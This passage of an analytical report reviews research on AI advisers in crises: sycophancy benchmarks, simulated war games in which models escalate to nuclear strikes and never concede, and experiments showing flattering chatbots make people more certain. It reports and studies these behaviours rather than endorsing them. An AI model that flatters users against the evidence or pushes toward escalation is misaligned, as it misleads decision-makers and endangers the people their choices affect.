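The researchers then compared how often each model accepted a claim from the user with how often it accepted the same claim from a source described as reliable. In half of these questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the claim was correct. Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so it would look much better on an ordinary sycophancy test. But Opus 5 also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user also made models less willing to accept good corrections. In models with accessible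 internals, disabling a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable sources.

This could be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a government tunes its model to resist the president's opinions, and an admiral then enters a radar report showing that the blockading fleet has turned around. A model that behaves as Opus 5 did in this test might stick to its earlier assessment. One that behaves like Sonnet 5 would probably accept the report, but might also accept the president's hunch. Buyers therefore need to know both how often an AI adviser gives way to unsupported opinions and how often it accepts well-supported news.

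### Testing with hawks and doves

Most of these tests concern personal conduct, exam questions, medicine or money. The policy questions from Pradhan and colleagues are the closest to a crisis decision, because they have no agreed answer and the user states a leaning, but they cover subjects such as universal basic income. None of the tests described here varies how hawkish the user is, though CSIS varied the country receiving the advice.

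The results could depend heavily on the subject of the question. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high for a question that strongly invited sycophancy as for an average question, but only 5.6 times as high for a highly sycophantic model as for an average model. How a model handles quarrels between friends may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would handle a blockade.

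A direct test would not be expensive. A researcher could present the blockade and its five options to a model three times, first without stating a view, then as a hawk, then as a dove, and calculate s from the three recommendations. Adding a reliable report halfway through would show whether the model still responds to evidence. The researcher would need to repeat this over dozens of invented crises. Force would have to be the better choice in some of them, because otherwise a model that always urged restraint would appear to be resisting pressure from hawkish users.

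## Model tests: do language models favour escalation on their own?

Besides following the user, a model may have its own bias toward force (m in the formula for agreeable advice). Researchers test for this bias by putting models into invented crises, offering actions that range from talks to nuclear strikes, and counting how often the models choose each one. In some studies the model plays a head of government and tries to win, and in others it advises one. The most alarming results come from models playing leaders, but governments are more likely to use models as advisers.

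### Early tests on models since replaced

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early study in 2024. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days (design described in Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings, escalated most. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, but it suggests that the training that makes models agreeable may also make them more restrained.

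*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a game about a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. (The figure of 107 experts sometimes given counts only the first batch, whose backgrounds the researchers used to create simulated players.) Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on nine.

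All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Oddly, adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

The simulated teams were poor at disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues describe the teams' discussions as a "farcical harmony". Making the players pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. A staff that asked one of these models to simulate a cabinet debate would have got something like groupthink, without the social pressure that Janis blamed for it.

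The benchmark CSIS published in 2025 used 400 scenarios and over 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. The advice varied by country and differed greatly between models. Elbaum and Panter note that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet all the models strongly preferred cooperation on questions about diplomacy, so a model's behaviour in a crisis was a poor guide to its general approach to foreign policy.

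### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a plot to overthrow the government.

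On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and told only the side whose choice it had replaced.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven ran from diplomatic protest through sanctions to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, and included forward deployments, a demonstration explosion, strikes on military targets, threats against cities and finally an attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave the models a description of each option but not the number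 used to score it.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. When the models de-escalated, they used less force but conceded nothing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so nuclear pressure seldom worked.

The paper gives its most quoted figure, 95%, for both nuclear signalling and nuclear use. In 20 of the 21 games both sides made nuclear signals, and in 20 of 21 at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher. The exception on nuclear use was GPT-5.2 playing itself, which went 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Reports of the study differ on what the 95% refers to. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose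 nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, while Payne, quoted in the same release, applies it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports it as nuclear use.

The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action from a tactical strike upward, which includes two options that only threaten an attack on cities. Models made such threats three times when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If neither side used one later in those games, the true count could be as low as 17 of 21.

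The rates for individual models are lower, because a game counts toward the 95% for use if either side crossed the line.

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Tactical strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of its games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

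Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it expected the enemy to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through a simulated accident. The model had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically went as far as deploying nuclear weapons forward. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it crossed that threshold every time and won 75% of them. It was behind on the last turn of the mineral race and ordered a nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude typically went as far as threatening cities, with or without a deadline.

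However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges in a footnote. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a threat to the regime's survival. High stakes alone might have made GPT-5.2 more forceful. An appendix mentions earlier rounds in which the model held back even in the first-strike scenario when the game did not enforce a deadline. This suggests the deadline was the cause, but Payne does not list those rounds among the nine open-ended games.

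### Eight models as nuclear advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) cast the model as an adviser and told it to recommend one course of action for a given political scenario. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, with 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal.

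The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country receiving the advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force and using it. The researchers' "nuclear-option rate" is the share of answers that chose either of the last two.

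| Model | No escalation | Nuclear-option rate | Prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 10% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 13% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 16% | 37% | 27% |
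| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 23% | 31% | 34% |

Every model recommended no escalation more often than any other option. Almost all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. A model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40% of the time.

Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so these figures do not show whether the models are too forceful or too timid. A nuclear threat, for example, may be a reasonable response to losing half of one's arsenal. The list of options also constrained the models. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all four subjects, the alternatives the models proposed tended to combine listed options or add conditions,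 such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### The same question, asked again

All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations, and on 11% they included both a nuclear option and no escalation. An aide who asked the model only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

This instability affects how to read the averages. DeepSeek has the second-highest nuclear-option rate, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so its advice is better described as erratic than consistently hawkish. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

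Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the model. On average, the eight models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. For GLM, the figures were 55% and 13%. Claude was the exception, recommending nuclear options most often to Pakistan and France. Some of these differences may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of sampled answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

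The United States also had the lowest average rate of any country, although the 2025 benchmark found models more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States than when advising Russia or China. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the benchmark counted every kind of escalation and tested different models. But a government could not have used the older result to predict the newer one.

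Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of pressure by adding two sentences to some prompts, stating that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people were calling for a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences raised the nuclear-option rate from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 25% for GLM. The rates for the other five models did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a smaller, tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

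This is the closest the study comes to testing the influence of hawks. The rise may not be sycophancy, because the prompt attributed the call for a strike to other people, not the user. The sentences about the danger and the hawks also always appeared together, so either might have caused the rise.

A model's record on escalation is a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended not escalating more often than any other model, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements 69% of the time. Claude had a low nuclear-option rate but rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Each of the eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

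### Three explanations for escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating games between AI models as evidence about real nuclear crises. They argue that war games exist to study human judgment under pressure, so a game without people shows only how the models behave. This is a good reason not to read Payne's study as a forecast of war between governments. It matters less to someone choosing an AI adviser, who needs to know how the models behave.

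Panda and Reddie find it plausible that the models escalate because of their training data, though they do not claim to have tested this. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and relatively little of it covers how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

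League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the game. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players who set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The two sides avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so they say they cannot tell whether the goal, the models or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

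Payne's rules give some support to their suspicion. Territory went to whichever side took the more forceful action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A concession therefore lost ground unless the other side conceded at least as much. Threats against cities also counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. The briefings encouraged escalation too. The alliance scenario warned that backing down would drive allies away, and the first-strike scenario stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". These incentives make it less surprising that no model made a concession.

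The rules were the same for every model, so they cannot be the whole explanation. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. All three models were probably trained on much the same books on strategy, in which case training data alone does not explain the contrast either. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that gives way when defeat looks certain, but outsiders cannot check this without access to OpenAI's training records.

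The models might also have been repeating history. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. But the two powers in Payne's study resembled the United States and the Soviet Union just before the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended without nuclear use, so a model repeating that history should have been more restrained.

To settle part of the dispute, League and Dawson propose running the game a few hundred times with the same model and scenario, varying only whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they pick moves from a menu. This would cost little compared with most AI research.

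### Reducing escalation with simple changes

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored every action from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. They then changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and ran each setup ten times.

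| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words on how escalation happens | – | 8% |
| Model first writes about balancing its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries in the game still escalated over the two weeks, but the lowest temperature setting and the de-escalation instruction each cut the final day's escalation score by about 40%. Nuclear attacks disappeared with the de-escalation instruction. Giving the model facts about escalation reduced it much less than making the model write about restraint before acting.

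One nuclear attack adds as much to the score as 30 rounds of peace talks subtract, so a model that occasionally picks an extreme action at random will look hawkish on average even if its usual choice is mild. Lowering the temperature removes many of these random choices. Jensen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting might have made the answers more consistent, and perhaps led DeepSeek to choose nuclear options less often.

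Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one game is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially as the game did not measure whether the countries achieved anything besides avoiding escalation, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. Their results also show that a few words of instruction can easily change the advice, and someone who wanted bolder options could presumably write a sentence with the opposite effect.

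### How stable is the lean?

Models differ, on average, in how much they favour escalation. When Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models two at a time, 27 of the 28 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. But each model's leaning changes with the country, the scenario and the instructions. Answers also vary randomly, so a leader who asks only once may get one that differs from the model's average.

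As advisers, all eight models recommended restraint more often than any other option, so the evidence does not support the claim that language models always favour force. To learn how its own system leans, a government would have to test that system with its own instructions and its own country in the question, ask every question several times, and repeat the tests after each update. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these two studies of nuclear crises were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are older than those in the latest tests of sycophancy.

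### Playing a leader and advising one

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two 2026 studies. It reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher in 64% of its games as a leader, but recommended using nuclear weapons less than 0.01% of the time as an adviser. The many chances to use them in each game do not explain the gap, because a model that chose a nuclear strike once in every 10,000 turns would do so in only about one 20-turn game in 500.

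Most of the difference must therefore come from the role, the rules or the situations, but neither study varied the role alone. The role may well matter, as it seemed to for o4-mini in the business experiment by Barkett and colleagues. Someone could test this directly by having a model play the same nuclear crisis twice, once as the president and once as the president's adviser.

Tests that ask single questions may also make models look more cautious than they would be over a long crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which three older models chose military targets. The average score for the civilian harm they would accept rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late turns. These models also chose actions rather than advising a leader, but an adviser that a leader consults every day would face the same worsening situation and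 the same record of earlier decisions.

In practice, the two roles can be hard to separate, because staff usually tell the model what the government wants and how long it has. In League and Dawson's game, models playing leaders turned to nuclear weapons when they had an explicit goal, and in Payne's they did so when they had a deadline. In the blockade crisis, an aide might give a model adviser both by asking how the protecting state can force the blockading fleet to withdraw before the island's food runs out in three weeks.

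## Experiments with people: what sycophantic AI advice does to choices

A model can flatter a leader or lean toward force without changing the decision, because the leader still has to act on the advice. Four research teams have tested how agreeable AI advice affects ordinary people. In one experiment, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In the others, it left people with more extreme attitudes, too confident in wrong guesses, or less willing to apologise. Much of the difference between these results comes from what each team compared the advice with.

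### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment in March 2026, with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decisions of the kind economists study. Participants might split $1,000 between savings and a share fund, estimate a tax bill, or rate a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. The researchers used nearly all the tasks from an earlier project, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

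Each participant did ten tasks. In each one, they read a problem and said which of two options they were leaning toward. Then, at random, they either went straight to the final decision or first chatted with an AI for two and a half to four minutes. The AI was either an ordinary chatbot, which imitated a consumer product such as ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic version with one extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both versions ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Participants were given a ready-made opening message stating which way they were leaning, and most sent it unedited.

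The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it, yet it moved people away from that side. Those leaning toward a higher number ended 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had not chatted, and those leaning toward a lower number ended 0.10 higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices on a task vary.) Without a chat, the two groups ended about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth.

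| Compared with no chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the user's side | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of opposite-leaning people | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in how sure they were that their own side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, where no answer is correct | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, where one answer is correct | −0.12 | −0.10 |

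All the changes in the table are in standard deviations. The −0.03 is not distinguishable from zero, and the −0.07 and −0.10 are no longer significant after adjustment for differences between people and tasks.

Extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the convergence without driving choices apart. The estimate makes an average widening of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. But the more sycophantic chatbot made each group surer that its own side was right, even though each chose much what it would have chosen anyway. That is dangerous when a hawk will give an order only if sure enough, because the added confidence could lead to the order.

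In the formula for agreeable advice, the gap shrinks by a proportion w(1 − s), where w is the weight people give the advice and s is the chatbot's pull toward the user. If w was 0.4, these results imply that s was about 0.5 for the ordinary chatbot and about 0.9 for the more sycophantic one. These values are rough, because the experiment measured neither w nor the chatbot's own lean. They suggest that an ordinary chatbot is well short of the point at which advice makes people more extreme, but that one sentence of instruction can move it most of the way there.

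Two of the published conversations illustrate the difference. In one task, three strangers each had $3 and secretly decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant leaned toward giving little and asked the ordinary chatbot to work through the returns. It explained that giving nothing earned the individual the most, but when asked what it would do, it said it would probably contribute a moderate amount. The participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning gave nothing after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their instincts and caution throughout. Two conversations prove little, since people differ, but the averages show the same pattern.

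The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of these the change was too small to distinguish from chance. It widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

### Why agreeable advice moderated people

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot moderated people's views mainly by giving them information. On tasks with a correct answer, people who chatted with it made smaller errors. Across all tasks, people who leaned in opposite directions converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts, and less when a larger share of its arguments favoured the user's view. Flattering language mattered less than the balance of arguments. So a memo that opens by praising the president's judgment may do little harm if its arguments are balanced.

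Another possible explanation for the convergence is that chatting gave people three minutes to think about the problem, whatever the chatbot said. People who went straight to the decision did not get that time. The researchers found no link between the length of a chat and the amount of convergence, but this is a weak test because nearly all the chats lasted about three minutes. A better test would have given some participants three minutes with a blank page. Still, extra time alone does not explain why the more sycophantic chatbot, which took just as long, had almost no effect on choices.

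Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and senior researchers did no better than junior ones. Sycophancy came first in the survey, which may have steered them toward that answer. The survey also used a slightly different measure, on which choices still converged, but by 0.13 standard deviations rather than 0.22.

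### Quarrels in which the user was wrong

The participant experiments by Cheng and colleagues, part of the *Science* study of 11 models, seem to support the experts' view. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

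People who received the endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

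Labelling advice as AI-written did not reduce its influence. In one experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, although endorsement affected both groups equally. Requiring a label on every AI-written cabinet memo might therefore make ministers think less of the memo without making them less influenced by it.

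These effects are large, but they are differences between two kinds of advice. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, and they left out neutral replies because readers tended to take them as endorsement. Suppose someone would have rated themselves 4 out of 7 with no advice. A one-point difference could mean that endorsement raised the rating to 5 and disapproval left it at 4, or that endorsement left it at 4 and disapproval lowered it to 3. Flattery would have made the person more stubborn only in the first case.

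### A number puzzle and four political arguments

The rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths also had no group working without AI. People found the rule about five times as often with random even numbers as with an ordinary chatbot. Another version of the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but was not told which examples to show. People using it found the rule no less often than those using the ordinary one (11.8% against 5.9%). People were held back by a lack of examples that could prove them wrong, rather than by the praise.

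When a chatbot deliberately contradicted each guess, only 14.1% of users found the rule, about half the share who found it with random examples, although the contradicted users' confidence did fall by about 21 points out of 100. An adviser that always opposes the leader still bases its advice on the leader's opinion, and it may miss facts that bear on neither side of the argument.

Random examples are a demanding comparison, because few people look for evidence that way. Since the psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle in 1960, studies have found that people mostly test numbers that fit their own guess, so someone working alone might have done as badly as someone with the ordinary chatbot. The confidence results are easier to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because an ordinary chatbot made people somewhat surer of their answers in both experiments.

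In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political attitudes, which are closer to a leader's convictions. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and its users also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes, and that chatbots explicitly made sycophantic or the opposite shifted them only some of the time. The title therefore describes an effect that models can have when they are instructed to flatter.

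### How the comparison changes the answer

These results can all be right if the studies compare the chatbot with different alternatives. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hawk would choose 8 on the ten-point scale of force with no advice, 7.4 after talking to an ordinary chatbot and 6 after talking to a blunt critic. With the same hawk and chatbot, a researcher who compares the chatbot with no advice would find that it makes the choice 0.6 points less forceful, while one who compares it with the critic would find that it makes the choice 1.4 points more forceful.

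| Experiment | Advice tested | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots | No chat | What happens when people who had no adviser get a chatbot |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement | Disapproval | What people lose if a flatterer takes the place of a critic |
| Batista and Griffiths | Examples chosen by an ordinary chatbot | Random examples | How far a chatbot falls short of unbiased evidence |
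| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbots told to flatter or to do the opposite | Standard models, which had no effect | How much instructions can change a chatbot's influence |

Whether people seem to like flattery depends on what it is compared with. Cheng's participants preferred endorsement to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more flattering one.

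A head of government doesn't fit well into any of these rows. Leaders already have advisers, so the useful comparison is between the chatbot's advice and what those advisers would have said in the same time. Cheng's comparison is the closer guide if the chatbot replaces ten minutes with a frank adviser, while Conlon and Schwardmann's is closer if it replaces ten minutes of thinking alone or meeting with a cabinet that has stopped arguing. None of the four experiments compared AI advice with advice from a person who knew the subject and had something to lose by disagreeing.

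The results also depend on how the cases were selected. Cheng and colleagues built their imagined disputes from posts in which the crowd had blamed the user and GPT-4o had not, so endorsing the user was bad advice by design, much as Janis's cases were mostly decisions that had already failed. This is a sound way to measure the damage flattery does when the user is wrong, but it can't show how often users who ask for advice are wrong, or how often the chatbot has useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks weren't chosen because the chatbot got them wrong, so they give a better idea of the average effect, though an average can hide a few very bad outcomes.

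One real disagreement remains, about whether people notice flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that users expect some and discount it. Their evidence is modest: the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, against 0.10 among people who used it less. Nobody was randomly assigned to use AI often, so frequent users may instead ask better questions. But Cheng's participants often called the sycophantic model "objective," "fair" or "honest," and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Rathje and colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, write of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI." The evidence for blindness looks a little stronger, because it includes what people said about the advice they received.

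### Cadets, aircraft and wrong advice

Researchers have also studied how people use AI advice on military tasks, though without flattery. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, which were sometimes partly hidden. Most then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

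The study looked for both automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. This is a concern for governments because many senior officials have used a chatbot, but few have studied the technology.

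Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, an estimated 8% of cadets followed the AI into an error when it was wrong, compared with 18% of the public, after adjustment for skill at the task and other differences. This may be because the cadets knew more about AI and worried more about its dangers, but the experiment did not test their training separately. The public also took the test earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

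Both groups' reported rate of rejecting correct AI advice, about 45% of rounds, is probably too high. Judging by the totals, it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, so there was nothing to change.

The cadets paid little attention to whether the adviser was human or artificial. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. A contractor's claim that a system is "extensively tested" could lead officers to give its advice more weight, whether or not anyone had tested it for sycophancy.

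Under real pressure, people may also ignore a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it.

### Would leaders react the same way?

None of the four sycophancy experiments involved officials or a crisis. The aircraft test involved future officers, but the advice was not tailored to their views. Any conclusions about presidents are therefore extrapolations, some safer than others.

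The optimistic result may not extend to leaders, mainly because of their expertise. If ordinary people converged because the chatbot told them facts they lacked, a leader with an intelligence service may have less to learn from it. A chatbot can't look up whether an enemy admiral has orders to fire. When it has few new facts to offer, it mostly contributes a selection of arguments, and that selection favours the user. Power may weaken the influence of both the facts and the arguments, since See and colleagues found that powerful people take less advice of any kind.

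Convictions could matter as much. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may work more strongly on questions tied to a person's identity. In their moral tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations and the more sycophantic one widened it by 0.08. These results hint at such an effect but don't establish it, because neither figure is distinguishable from zero or from the results for other tasks. Cheng's experiments hint at the opposite, since the effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels than when they imagined someone else's. Perhaps people are harder to move with praise or blame when they have a settled view of a dispute, as a president who campaigned on standing up to an enemy probably does.

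Leaders may word their questions in ways that invite more sycophancy than in the experiment. Most participants sent a message saying only that they were "leaning" one way. Dubois and colleagues found that models become more sycophantic as users sound more certain, so a leader who announces a conviction would probably hear fewer opposing arguments than the participants did.

The effects of stakes and time pressure are harder to judge. The largest prizes in most of the tasks were a few dollars. A leader with lives at risk might check the advice more carefully or have staff to do it, but there may also be no time to check anything. The aircraft test had a time limit, but the rounds with less time also had more hidden parts, so it can't isolate the effect of haste. Participants in the chatbot experiment had at least two and a half minutes to discuss one small decision, longer than a crisis staff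 can spend on some questions.

The effect of consulting a chatbot repeatedly about the same decision remains almost untested. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment reacted to the chatbot in much the same way from their first task to their tenth, but each task was a new problem. Nobody returned to the same decision day after day while an opinion hardened, which is how the simulated users of Chandra and colleagues became certain of falsehoods. The participants also decided alone, though the experiment asked them to guess what other people would choose. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people with opposite leanings gave more similar guesses. Ministers who had each consulted a chatbot might likewise agree more closely about what their colleagues think before a cabinet discussion begins.

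An experiment with officials could settle much of this, but a single war game would be too small. Suppose 200 officials each make one decision about the blockade, half of them after consulting an AI. If their choices vary as much as those of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, the margin of error would be about twice the size of the effect being studied. If each official made one decision in each of ten crises, some with advice and some without, 200 officials would be roughly enough to compare advice from one chatbot with no advice. Testing a more sycophantic version as well would take about 100 more officials.

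## Reported cases: leaders and commanders who consult AI

No one has run such an experiment with officials, so the evidence about leaders consists of a few press reports and interview remarks. These can establish that a leader asked a chatbot a question, but they rarely include the exact question or the full answer, and they can't show what the leader would have done without the chatbot.

### Trump's question about Maduro

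The fullest account of a head of government consulting AI during a confrontation is in *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a long TIME profile of President Trump. The account is only three short paragraphs, which Goddard (2026) quotes in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*. Elon Musk came to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a "clandestine meeting", and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro the next month, celebrations broke out, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious."

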